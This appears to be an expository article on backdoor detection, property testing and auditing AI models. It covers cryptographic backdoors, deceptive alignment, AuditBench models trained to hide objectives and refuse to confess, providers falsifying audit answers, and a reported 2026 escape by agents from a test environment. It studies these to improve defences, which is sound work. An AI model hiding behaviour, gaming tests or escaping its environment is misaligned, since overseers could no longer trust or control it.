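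4. The value F(K, y) now looks random even to someone who can read the punctured key, so it hides m completely.

By definition, the obfuscator only has to make two programs with the same outputs look alike, which doesn't guarantee that K stays hidden. Puncturing supplies a second program with the same outputs, from which the important value is missing.

A stronger kind of obfuscation would make a program reveal nothing beyond what a querier could learn from its answers. In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for all programs. Bogdanov and Rosen called the weaker kind, indistinguishability obfuscation, uncertain in their survey, written after attacks had broken several proposed constructions. In 2021, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Sahai constructed an indistinguishability obfuscator from well-studied assumptions, but it is far too slow for practical use.

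### Recognising a trigger with the whole model in hand

A backdoor is a change to a machine-learning model that alters its output on a secret trigger and almost nowhere else. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, Alignment Research Center, 2025) studies when a defender who has the complete model can recognise the trigger. The defender only has to judge whether one given input is the trigger, because finding a trigger from the model alone can be infeasible.

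They define a game for a class of functions with one-bit outputs:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution over inputs and a function f from the class.
2. The referee draws the trigger at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the class. It must differ from f at the trigger, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
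4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either f with a new random input, or f* with the trigger.
5. The defender, who has the function's full description, accepts or rejects the input.

It matters that the attacker chooses f before seeing the trigger. Take the class of functions that output 1 at a single input and 0 everywhere else, with all inputs equally likely. If the attacker saw the trigger first, it could choose an f that outputs 1 at the trigger and an f* that outputs 1 at another random input. Whichever function the defender received, it would almost always see a single 1 at a random place and an input where the output is 0, so it could only guess. In the actual game, f almost certainly outputs 0 at the trigger. The attacker then has to choose the function that outputs 1 there as f*, and the defender can reject any input whose output is 1.

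### Defence without a time limit

If the defender has unlimited time, the result depends almost entirely on the class's VC dimension, d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class produce every possible pattern of outputs. VC dimension also governs how many examples a learner needs. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender can win with probability at least 1 − 15dε. They also proved that no defender can guarantee more than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2 or 1/2, whichever is larger, since guessing always wins half the time.

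With d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, the best guarantee is therefore between 98.5 and 99.95 per cent. With ε = one in a thousand, the defender can do essentially no better than guess. In that case the attacker uses a set of inputs on which every pattern is possible, starts from a random pattern and flips the output at the trigger, which produces another random pattern.

The defender predicts what f would output at the given input. For ε = one in a million, it draws about 200,000 random examples of the function it received, and with probability at least 80 per cent none of them falls where f and f* differ. A learning algorithm uses these examples to predict the output, with an error rate of at most 0.5 per cent. The defender repeats this many times with new examples and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the function's actual output.

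This defence works from examples and doesn't use the function's description. But the condition on ε is strict for large models. If a neural network's VC dimension is about a billion, the proof guarantees better than a coin toss only when f and f* differ on fewer than one input in 30 billion.

### Defence in polynomial time

The learning algorithm in that proof takes exponential time, but if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from random examples, the defender can use it instead. So every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable, meaning that a polynomial-time defender can win with high probability once ε is small enough.

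The converse fails if programs can look up values in a shared random table. If the table gives each of 2^n keys its own random function, no efficient algorithm can learn these functions, but any two differ on about half of all inputs. The attacker therefore has no valid f* to choose, and the defender can accept everything. Christiano and colleagues also describe a version in which each function may have one output overwritten. The attacker then has valid choices, but the defender can check the function's description to see whether the given input is the overwritten one. They conjecture that a PRF could replace the random table, but their proof doesn't carry over directly because two keys of a PRF might produce nearly the same function.

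They proved that no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscators exist. The proof combines obfuscation with a punctured PRF. The defender can read every gate and run the circuit on any input, but can't tell whether someone has changed its output on the given input. A complete description of a function can therefore hide one value of the original function, just as a punctured key does.

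It is not known whether the same holds for circuits of logarithmic depth, which are hard to learn under a standard cryptographic assumption.

### Checking the depth of a decision tree

Decision trees have a defence that is much faster than learning. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time, branches on its value, and ends at a leaf marked 0 or 1. The defender follows the given input to its leaf, counts the different bits read along the way, and rejects the input if the count is too high. This takes about as long as evaluating the tree once.

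The method assumes that all inputs are equally likely, so a random input reaches a given leaf with probability 2^−k, where k is the number of different bits on the path. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the defender accepts a 1 per cent risk of error. The defender rejects leaves that a random input reaches with probability 1 in 100,000 or less, which are those with k ≥ 17. There are at most 1,000 of these, so a random input lands in one at most 1 per cent of the time.

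Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf with k bits in f and one with k* bits in f*. The two functions disagree on every input that reaches both leaves, and a random input does so with probability at least 2^−(k + k*). That probability can't exceed ε. If ε is below 10^−10 and the defender would accept the leaf in f, then f* must have a leaf that the defender rejects, because an attacker can't change so few outputs without adding a long path.

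Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it examines how the function computed its output. Extending the idea to other functions is difficult. Thomas Read found a formula that differs from the AND of two bits at only one input, even though every gate receives each pattern of gate inputs with probability at least 1/8 when the formula's input is random. A defender looking for rare patterns at the gates would miss the trigger unless it first rewrote the formula in a more revealing form.

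Deceptive alignment motivates the research. This is the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when it sees signs that it is in training and to behave differently when it doesn't. In this analogy, f is a fully cooperative model and the trigger is an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating. But nobody draws that input at random, so theorems about the game don't apply directly. Christiano and colleagues also doubt that the defence based on learning would carry over, because it trains new models in much the same way as the deceptive one was trained.

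They see more promise in mechanistic defences and in giving the defender more information. Developers have a model's training data and can observe the whole training process. In the proof about circuits, the comparable information would be the unpunctured key, with which a defender could easily recognise the trigger.

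## The linearity test: what a few queries can certify

The defender in Christiano and colleagues' game has the complete model and tries to judge a single input. For some kinds of function, someone who can only ask for outputs can use a few hundred queries to certify how the function behaves on nearly all inputs.

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron set out the general task in *Property Testing and Its Connection to Learning and Approximation*. A property is a set of functions, and a function is ε-far from it if it differs from every function in the set on at least a fraction ε of inputs. A tester should accept functions that have the property and reject functions that are ε-far from it, each with probability at least, say, 2/3. It may give either answer for functions in between. If it had to reject those too, it would often have to query every input, because a single wrong output can break a property.

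### Three queries per check

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld published a test for linear functions in 1990, as part of a method for checking programs. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) calls it the unofficial beginning of property testing.

Among functions from n bits to one bit, the linear ones are the parities (XORs of some of the input bits). They are also exactly the functions for which

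f(x) ⊕ f(y) = f(x ⊕ y)

for all x and y. The test picks x and y at random, queries f at x, y and x ⊕ y, and checks this equation. For example, let f XOR the first and third bits of a three-bit input, and take x = 110 and y = 011. Then f(110) = 1, f(011) = 1 and f(101) = 0, so the check passes.

A linear function passes every check, while a function that is ε-far from linear fails each check with probability at least ε. For ε = 0.01, such a function passes 300 independent checks with probability at most 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent. Each check takes three queries, so 900 queries are enough to reject the function with probability at least 95 per cent, however long the inputs are.

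*Property Testing* (Ron, 2008) treats testing as a relaxation of learning. For million-bit inputs, there are 2^1,000,000 parities and each answer gives one bit of information, so a learner needs a million queries to identify the parity. The tester still needs only 900 to establish that the function is close to some parity.

### Why functions far from linear fail

The proof in O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, which comes from Mihir Bellare and colleagues, uses the same correlations as a linear distinguisher. Write the outputs as +1 and −1, so that XOR becomes multiplication. A check passes if f(x) · f(y) · f(x ⊕ y) is 1 and fails if it is −1, so

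Pr[pass] = ½ + ½ · average of f(x) · f(y) · f(x ⊕ y)

As in the algorithm for learning AC⁰ circuits, f is a sum of parities weighted by their correlations c with f, and the squares of these weights add up to 1. Putting this sum in place of each of the three factors gives many terms, each containing three parities. A term averages to zero over random x and y unless all three parities are the same, so only the cubes of the weights remain:

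average = sum of all c³ ≤ (largest c) · (sum of all c²) = largest c

A parity with correlation c agrees with f on a fraction (1 + c)/2 of inputs. If f is ε-far from every parity, the largest c is at most 1 − 2ε, and f passes the test with probability at most 1 − ε.

The bound is also informative for functions that fail many checks. According to *Gowers Uniformity, Influence of Variables, and PCPs*, a function that passes with probability ½ + δ agrees with some linear function on at least a ½ + δ fraction of inputs. A function that passes 60 per cent of checks therefore has a correlation of at least 0.2 with some parity. Given that parity, a linear distinguisher would need only a few hundred queries.

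The bound is loose for functions very close to linear. If f differs from a parity on 1 per cent of inputs, a check fails whenever an odd number of its three answers are wrong, which happens nearly 3 per cent of the time. About 100 checks therefore give the detection probability that the bound guarantees for 300.

Complexity theorists use the test in probabilistically checkable proofs, which a verifier can check by reading them at a few randomly chosen places. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) describes linearity testing as the key component of a version with exponentially long proofs.

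### What a pass leaves open

Suppose someone flips a parity's output on one input in a million. The 900 queries hit a flipped input with probability below 0.1 per cent, so the altered function almost always passes. If only a single 128-bit input is wrong, no feasible number of random queries will find it. A pass therefore doesn't certify any particular output. For the same reason, an auditor with a limited number of random queries can't rule out very rare faults in an AI model.

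The 95 per cent figure means that a function at least 1 per cent away from linear would fail the test at least 95 times in 100. It is not the probability that a function that passes is nearly linear, which also depends on how plausible linearity was beforehand.

### Getting the right answer from a faulty function

A querier can often get the correct output at a faulty input without knowing that the input is faulty. To find the right value at x, it picks a random r and computes

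f(x ⊕ r) ⊕ f(r)

For functions on ordinary numbers, the formula is f(x + r) − f(r). If f were linear, the contributions of r would cancel and leave f(x). If f instead differs from some linear function on a fraction ε of inputs, r and x ⊕ r are each uniformly random on their own, so f is wrong at each with probability ε. The result is therefore right with probability at least 1 − 2ε for every x.

In the three-bit example, suppose f wrongly outputs 1 at 101. With r = 011, the querier asks for f(110) and f(011). Both are 1, so their XOR is 0, the correct value. Asking for f(101) directly would always give the wrong value.

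If ε = 0.01, a single try succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time, and the majority of 21 tries is wrong with probability below 10^−13. These figures hold even if an attacker planted the faults and chose x, because the attacker can't predict r.

Self-correction gives the value of the nearest linear function. Whether the user wants that value depends on whether the function was supposed to be linear.

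### No efficient test for small circuits

The linearity test works because a function f that is far from linear violates the rule f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for many pairs of inputs x and y. If PRFs exist, no efficient test can recognise functions that a small circuit can compute.

For functions from 128 bits to one bit, we call a circuit small if it has at most a million gates. AES with a fixed key and only one output bit kept has a small circuit, with tens of thousands of gates. *Unconditional Quantum PAC Learning Advantage in the Large Error Regime* (2026) notes that, in the general theory, fixing the key of the Goldreich–Goldwasser–Micali tree likewise leaves a circuit of polynomial size.

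A random function is almost certainly far from every small circuit. There are fewer than 2^(44 million) circuits with a million two-input gates, but 2^(2^128) functions. Only about 2^(0.81 · 2^128) functions agree with a given circuit on at least three quarters of inputs. So the proportion of functions that come this close to at least one of these circuits is below 2^(−0.18 · 2^128).

A tester for small circuits would therefore accept the keyed function with probability at least 2/3 and a random function with probability barely above 1/3. It would distinguish the two with an advantage of about 1/3, so an efficient tester would break the PRF.

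By the usual counting argument, a tester with unlimited time could succeed with the answers to about three billion random queries for ε = 0.01. But it would have to search through up to 2^(44 million) circuits for one that fits all the answers.

Finding the smallest circuit for a function may be hard even with the complete table of its outputs. *Truth Table Minimization of Computational Models* (2013) cites a result from 2000 that if this were easy, strong PRFs would not exist. A system's owner can prove that it has a small circuit by publishing the circuit, but an outsider generally can't establish this from the system's answers in reasonable time.

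### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Self-correction can help the buyer of a machine-learning model. Suppose a tax agency buys a model that flags suspicious returns, and the vendor has hidden a backdoor that makes the model approve any return with a certain small change to the address. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a vendor can plant backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect.

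Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a buyer can sometimes remove such a backdoor anyway, using only queries to the model. They borrow Or Zamir's comparison to hand washing, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The buyer doesn't have to trust the vendor, and can check the model's average accuracy on labelled examples from another source. But the buyer must know how the inputs are distributed and assume that the correct answers approximately follow a certain kind of rule. The defence succeeds if its output would be essentially the same whichever accurate model the vendor supplied.

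The first kind of rule is a weighted sum of parities in which no weight is small, so each parity's correlation with the rule is either zero or at least some τ. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm uses chosen queries to find every parity that has a large correlation with the vendor's model. A backdoor that affects few inputs barely changes these correlations, so it can't change the list. The buyer then estimates the weights from clean labelled examples and builds a new model, using only the list of parities from the vendor's model.

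This covers shallow decision trees, but the accuracy requirement is strict. For trees of depth 10 on 1,024 input bits, τ is 1/512, and the theorem applies only if the vendor's model is wrong on at most one input in 38 million.

The second kind of rule is a linear function of n real numbers, with inputs spread evenly over a convex region such as a ball. Here the buyer corrects one answer at a time. The formula f(x + r) − f(r) fails because x + r may lie outside the region, or in a part where the vendor has concentrated the errors. Goldwasser and colleagues instead draw two points on a line through x so that each point, on its own, is evenly distributed over the region. The model is then probably accurate at both points, and the straight line through its two outputs gives a value at x. Taking the median of several such values removes the effect of occasional bad points.

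This procedure magnifies small errors. In a 100-dimensional ball, half of the volume lies in the outermost 0.7 per cent of the radius. If x is the centre, the two points typically both lie near the surface, about 1 per cent of the radius apart. Extending the line back to the centre makes an error in either output about a hundred times larger. The vendor can still steer the corrected answer within this margin. A refined version uses clean examples to remove any systematic bias, if the noise in the correct labels is not malicious.

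For polynomials of degree d, the buyer uses d + 1 points on the line instead of two. The table compares the three methods, omitting constant factors. The figures for sums of parities are for decision trees of depth log n.

| Correct answers | Queries to the model | Clean examples | Learning from scratch | Growth of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of parities | polynomial in n | polynomial in n | quasi-polynomial time | constant factor |
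| Linear | independent of n | none | n examples | n |
| Polynomial of degree d | d | none | at least n^(constant · d) examples | (nd²)^d |

With n = 100 and d = 3, the last entry is 900³, or about 700 million, so the vendor's model would have to be extremely precise.

A common defence against small perturbations of an input is to average the model's answers at nearby points. This doesn't stop this kind of attacker, who can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input without noticeably reducing the average accuracy. Self-correction avoids the problem by querying points from all over the region.

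If the correct answers have no structure, a query reveals nothing about other inputs, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that the buyer might as well learn from labelled examples. They regard their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models, but it is unclear whether the tasks people give to large models have enough structure of this kind.

### Letting the model's owner do most of the work

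Audits often measure an average, such as a model's accuracy or the proportion of its answers that are harmful. Estimating an average to within g generally takes on the order of 1/g² evaluations, and each may need a human judge. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shifts most of this work to the model's owner, whom the auditor doesn't have to trust. An interactive proof of proximity is a property test in which the tester can also question a more powerful party that may lie.

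Suppose an owner claims 82 per cent accuracy for a model whose real accuracy is 80 per cent. An auditor working alone would need about 4,300 evaluations to tell these apart with a 5 per cent risk of error either way. In the simplest protocol, the auditor picks 10,000 random test cases, and the owner reports whether the model gets each one right. If the claim were true, the owner would report about 8,200 correct answers, give or take 80, so the auditor rejects any count below 8,120. The model really gets about 8,000 right, so the owner has to misreport about 120 cases to pass. The auditor then re-evaluates 250 of the cases, chosen at random, and finds at least one false report with 95 per cent probability.

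In general, the auditor needs on the order of 1/g evaluations and the owner 1/g². Couteau and colleagues proved that the auditor can't use fewer, apart from constant factors, and that the two parties together need on the order of 1/g². The protocol works even against an owner with unlimited computing power, so it needs no cryptographic assumption.

In another version, the owner doesn't send 10,000 separate reports, but states only the total and then the total for each half of the cases. The auditor picks one half at random, asks for the totals of its two halves, and continues until a single case remains, which it evaluates itself. The totals for two halves must add up to the total claimed for the whole, so an owner who starts with a false total can't make every later claim true. The auditor repeats this on the order of 1/g times.

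Both versions are harder to apply when human judges disagree. If the owner's judges and the auditor's give different yes-or-no verdicts on 3 per cent of cases, the method works only for gaps above 6 percentage points. With smaller gaps, an owner could pass off false reports as honest disagreement.

How much work the auditor saves also depends on where the test cases come from. If they come from real users, the auditor still has to collect on the order of 1/g² fresh cases, even though it evaluates far fewer. If a public program generates them, a lottery draw held after the owner has fixed the model can determine which cases to use. The owner then evaluates those cases once, and any number of auditors can check the results with about 1/g evaluations each.

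A certificate based on generated cases applies only to the distribution that the program produces. If no event's probability differs by more than one percentage point between generated and real data, the model's overall accuracy also differs by at most one point. But for a group that makes up 5 per cent of the generated cases, Couteau and colleagues' bound guarantees only that accuracy within the group differs by at most 50 points.

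The protocols also assume that the model stays the same throughout the audit. An owner who learned the test cases in advance could tune the model to them, and any later update requires a new certificate.

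## Auditing an AI model through its interface

An outside auditor of an AI model, like a distinguisher, can often only choose inputs and see the outputs. The 2022 theorem on undetectable backdoors by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues shows that this access may never reveal behaviour that someone has built into the model and that depends on a secret key.

Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a string r followed by its tag F(K, r), where F is a PRF with 128-bit outputs. Anyone with the key K can write such a prompt immediately. An auditor who knows exactly how the trigger works but doesn't have K has to guess tags, and the chance that a billion guesses include a correct one is only about 2^−98.

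But no one has shown that ordinary training produces functions of this kind. An auditor also has knowledge that a distinguisher lacks. The auditor can use the failures of earlier models to decide where to look for failures in a new one, whereas a PRF's outputs under one key don't help predict its outputs under another. The auditor may also know the right answers to many questions. If those answers follow a simple enough rule, self-correction can remove a backdoor that queries can't reveal.

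### How many tests a rare failure takes

A rare failure can escape testing even without cryptography. If each test query independently triggers the failure with probability ε, then m queries all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−mε). Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, concludes that ln(1/η)/ε queries keep the chance of missing it below η. For 95 per cent detection, this is about 3/ε. A failure that affects one query in a thousand takes 2,996 tests to detect at that rate. One that affects one query in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests, or about 460,000 for 99 per cent detection.

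These figures assume that the auditor recognises the failure on seeing it. A clean audit can still miss failures that occur often in a popular product. If a model answers a billion prompts a day, a failure with ε = 10^−5 occurs 10,000 times a day.

Real use can also differ from the tests. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that rarely meets snow in testing, and a customer who drives in snow on nearly every trip. Let δ be the probability of a trigger, such as snow, in real use, and let L be the difference in average loss between inputs with and without the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose one model is safe, and another fails on triggers but gives identical outputs everywhere else. Their average losses in real use differ by at least δL, but an auditor whose tests contain no triggers gets the same results from both. The auditor's estimate of average loss must therefore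 be wrong by at least half the difference for one of them.

Srivastava turns this argument into a bound for a passive auditor, who draws m tests at random from a fixed test distribution. For at least one of the two models, the expected error is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

With ε = 10^−5, δ = 0.1, L = 1 and 10,000 tests, the bound is 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. The theorem does not cover an auditor who thinks of snow and tests the car in it.

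An adaptive auditor can choose any input in the light of earlier answers. For this case, Srivastava scatters the triggers over all inputs with a random hash function, so that every new query hits one with probability ε however the auditor chooses it. The expected error is then at least

(εL/4)(1 − mε)

for some model in the class. With the same numbers, this is only about two in a million. The bound is much weaker because the hash makes triggers as rare in real use as in testing. For a failure to be common in use and still out of reach of every efficient querier, somebody has to supply the right inputs with the help of a secret, like the key K in the tag example. Srivastava proves a result of this type with a trapdoor function, which is easy to invert only for someone who has a secret.

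Both bounds describe the worst case, and Srivastava notes that they don't imply that typical trained models behave this way.

The same paper argues that an auditor with access to a model's internals avoids these limits. Suppose a probe reads the internals to flag inputs that activate the trigger, and its false positive and false negative rates add up to 10 per cent. About 1.2 million samples are then enough to estimate the average loss to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence. But this auditor also receives samples from real use, which the passive auditor lacked. Anyone with those samples could average the losses without a probe. By Hoeffding's inequality, which Srivastava also uses, about 18,400 samples would give the same accuracy and confidence, so the advantage in this theorem comes from the samples and not from access to the internals.

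### Changing two answers out of 400

All these calculations assume that the owner returns the model's real answers. Auditors often have to announce themselves, which gives the owner a chance to treat them differently. *Fade to grey* (Le Merrer and Tredan, 2026) cites the diesel scandal, in which a carmaker's vehicles lowered their emissions when they detected a test. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked Japanese regulators' searches of its public advertisement library, ran the same searches itself and deleted the scam advertisements it found, so the regulators saw fewer of them.

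A company can change the result of a fairness audit by giving very few false answers. Suppose a regulator allows a lender's approval rates for two groups to differ by at most 10 percentage points, and submits 200 applications from each group. The lender's model approves 120 from one group and 98 from the other, a gap of 11 points. If the lender reports two of the refusals in the second group as approvals, the gap falls to 10 points and the lender passes. Godinot and colleagues point out that two changed answers out of 400 hide a disparity of one percentage point. Each answer counts for more in a smaller group, so unbalanced samples make cheating easier.

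The auditor can plant canaries, which are test cases whose true answers the auditor already knows, for example from using the lender's public service as an ordinary customer. If the owner fails to recognise a canary with probability q and changes m of n answers, then k canaries expose the change with probability

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

With two changes in 400 answers and q = 0.8, an auditor catches the owner 2 per cent of the time using five canaries and 18 per cent of the time using 50.

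Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audited cases among many others. The model's owner first answers a large set of candidate cases and commits to the answers. The auditor then looks up a random sample of them by private information retrieval, an encryption method that lets someone read a database entry without revealing which one. With a one-gigabyte database, a lookup takes about 0.12 seconds.

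Suppose the auditor samples 400 answers from 2,000 candidates. Reducing the gap among all the candidates by one point takes ten changes instead of two. This is the same fraction of the answers, so each canary is no more likely to expose it. The protocol helps because the lender can't see the sample and has to allow for its gap being larger than the gap among all the candidates. If the lender approves about half of all applicants, the two gaps typically differ by about 4.5 points. By a rough calculation, the lender then needs to change about 80 answers to pass 95 per cent of the time, and five canaries have a 15 per cent chance of detecting this.

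Godinot and colleagues' formula gives a larger number of changes, but they prove only that this many are enough for the owner to pass, so the owner might need fewer. They used the formula to calculate detection rates on data about credit, criminal justice and hate speech, for an owner hiding half of its disparity. The protocol often roughly doubled the detection rate. In the hate-speech data, where the smaller language group made up about 8 per cent of the cases, detection remained very unlikely even with 50 canaries.

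The protocol also can't stop an owner from answering every candidate case with a fairer model than the one customers use. Only canaries whose answers came from the ordinary service would reveal the substitution.

### What the auditor already knows

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) proposes another remedy, in which the auditor collects examples with known correct answers and compares the owner's replies with them. Too many disagreements are grounds for suspicion, because an owner who changes answers to look fair will usually make some correct ones wrong.

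The auditor's examples have to stay private, because a public dataset doesn't help against an owner who cheats carefully. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that an owner who knows what the auditor expects can always choose answers that look both fair and honest, provided that such answers exist.

Even with a private dataset, an auditor can't detect a small manipulation, because they have to allow for the model's ordinary mistakes. A model with a 10 per cent error rate makes about 40 mistakes in 400 answers, give or take six, so two extra mistakes would not stand out. The method works better when the owner has a large disparity to hide and unmanipulated models rarely make mistakes on the task.

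Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, consider a more responsive owner, who watches the auditor's estimate of the disparity change and alters answers accordingly. Their auditor chooses queries adaptively and compares members of different groups. It can still estimate the disparity if the owner corrupts each comparison with probability below one half. The number of queries grows as it would with an honest owner, apart from extra terms that depend on how much the owner corrupts.

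An owner can also use a zero-knowledge proof to prove that a secret model reaches a stated accuracy on an audit dataset without revealing the model. But in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) engineered the training data so that a model certified as more than 99 per cent accurate on the audit set was less than 30 per cent accurate on new samples from the same distribution. The proof was valid, but it covered only the audit set. They propose a protocol whose guarantee extends to new samples. The interactive proofs described earlier avoid this problem if the auditor draws the test cases after the owner has fixed the model.

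### Four teams and a hidden objective

Experiments have also tested whether more access helps auditors find hidden behaviour. In a 2025 study led by Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The objective was to exploit flaws in the way training scored the model's answers. Three teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that access to the model's weights and training data led to success, while the team that could only query the model failed.

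A result from four teams is suggestive at best. Access to the weights also came with access to the training data, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a second game, run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

Human teams can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 as the auditor. They prepared 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. The agent could chat with the model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. They ran the agent 16 times on each model with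 each set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 35.5% |
| Choosing how the model's reply begins | no | about 35% |
| Choosing how replies begin, with many prompts written by a second model | no | 51.6% |
| Making the model write the user's next message, with many such prompts | no | 53.2% |
| Making the model continue plain text, with many such prompts | no | 58.0% |
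| Shifting internal activations towards honesty | yes | 22.3% |

The best tools worked without access to the model's internals, but they required the auditor to choose how a reply begins or bypass the chat format, which a company may not let its customers do.

Tools that read or changed internal activations helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. On these models, such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training, no tool of either kind improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

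The agent often failed to use evidence a tool had found. One model had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A tool that breaks activations into recognisable features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. In another case, the same tool helped the agent detect a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 in 16 with chat alone. The agent detected the bias in 15 of 16 runs by choosing how the model's replies began, with varied prompts. The benchmark therefore measures what one fairly small AI agent could do with each tool, and a better auditor might learn more from the model's internals.

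The agent was also told that every model had something to find, so the success rates don't measure how often an auditor would raise a false alarm about a harmless model or stop looking too early. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviour planted by narrow training may be easier to find than behaviour that develops more diffusely.

### Trading access for data

Goyal and colleagues studied to what extent more data or computing power can make up for limited access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit. They varied each probe's size, the number of queries it received, and how much of the audited model it could access.

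Access to the model's internal layers mattered little for estimating a fairness gap. With reasonably large probes, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Giving the probe access to the internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone.

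Access mattered much more when the task was to detect false answers. The owner sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored each probe by the probability that it gave a higher suspicion score to a random false answer than to a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe that had access to only the yes-or-no answer scored about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries. Revealing the model's numerical score and hidden layers raised the probes' average by nearly 0.2.

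That probe had to judge each answer in isolation. An auditor with canaries can detect false answers from outputs alone by comparing them with known answers. The simulated owner also handed over genuine internal values from the wrong input, whereas a real owner might try to invent values that fit.

The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. A probe trained on 3,000 conversations scored 0.90 on average when it used only the text and the probabilities of its words. When the probe also used one of the model's hidden layers, it scored 0.92 with 100 conversations and 0.98 with 3,000. Using more layers improved the score very little, except for one of the models.

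These probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind of lie it was close to chance. More training data often made this worse, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to the lies they had seen. An auditor looking for an unknown kind of deception can't count on the 0.99 score.

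### The case for more access, and a defence of less

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that queries alone are a poor basis for an audit. A model has far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they have repeatedly missed backdoors and prompts that bypass safeguards. Queries also don't show whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter. And a developer who knows the tests can fix the tested answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

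With white-box access, auditors can use the model's gradients to search for harmful inputs much more efficiently. They can also retrain the model briefly to see what it can do. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which training on a few harmful examples almost entirely removed a language model's safety measures, which suggests that the model already had the dangerous abilities.

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" also recommends giving auditors "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. To protect trade secrets, a company could let auditors run any analysis they like on its computers without letting them copy the weights.

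Le Merrer and Tredan accept that black-box methods are often inefficient, but say auditors seldom have a choice when a company controls the model. They also see an advantage in these methods, because they work on any model and keep working after a redesign. A white-box method may need rebuilding for each new system.

They also object that every fact an audit takes from the company is one more thing the company can falsify. In one proposal, the company declares what type of model it uses, and the auditor asks enough questions to prevent a later switch to an unfair model of that type. This can't work efficiently for large models, which are flexible enough to repeat all their audit answers and behave differently elsewhere. Le Merrer and Tredan recommend assumptions that are "as dark as possible", along with legal powers to check whatever the company discloses.

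The experiments suggest that whether an auditor needs a model's weights depends on what the auditor wants to know. For an average over a known population, honest outputs are enough, and a larger sample helps more than access to the weights. The case for access is stronger for hidden behaviour and false answers, although AuditBench shows that current tools for reading a model's internals don't yet deliver much of the benefit in practice. Full access also has limits, since Christiano and colleagues proved that even a defender who has the complete circuit may be unable to recognise a trigger.

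### Evaluators inside the companies

For several years, outside evaluators mostly tested models that were close to release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* reports that the company has given outsiders early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these outsiders assessed abilities such as working autonomously for long periods, deception and hacking.

Apollo Research, which does external testing itself, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a model's final version is too late. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Others depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which cannot be examined by querying the model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for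 sharing AI models. Apollo Research says that testing the final version could not have caught this problem, which arose much earlier in development.

Access widened during 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the nonprofit evaluator METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning.

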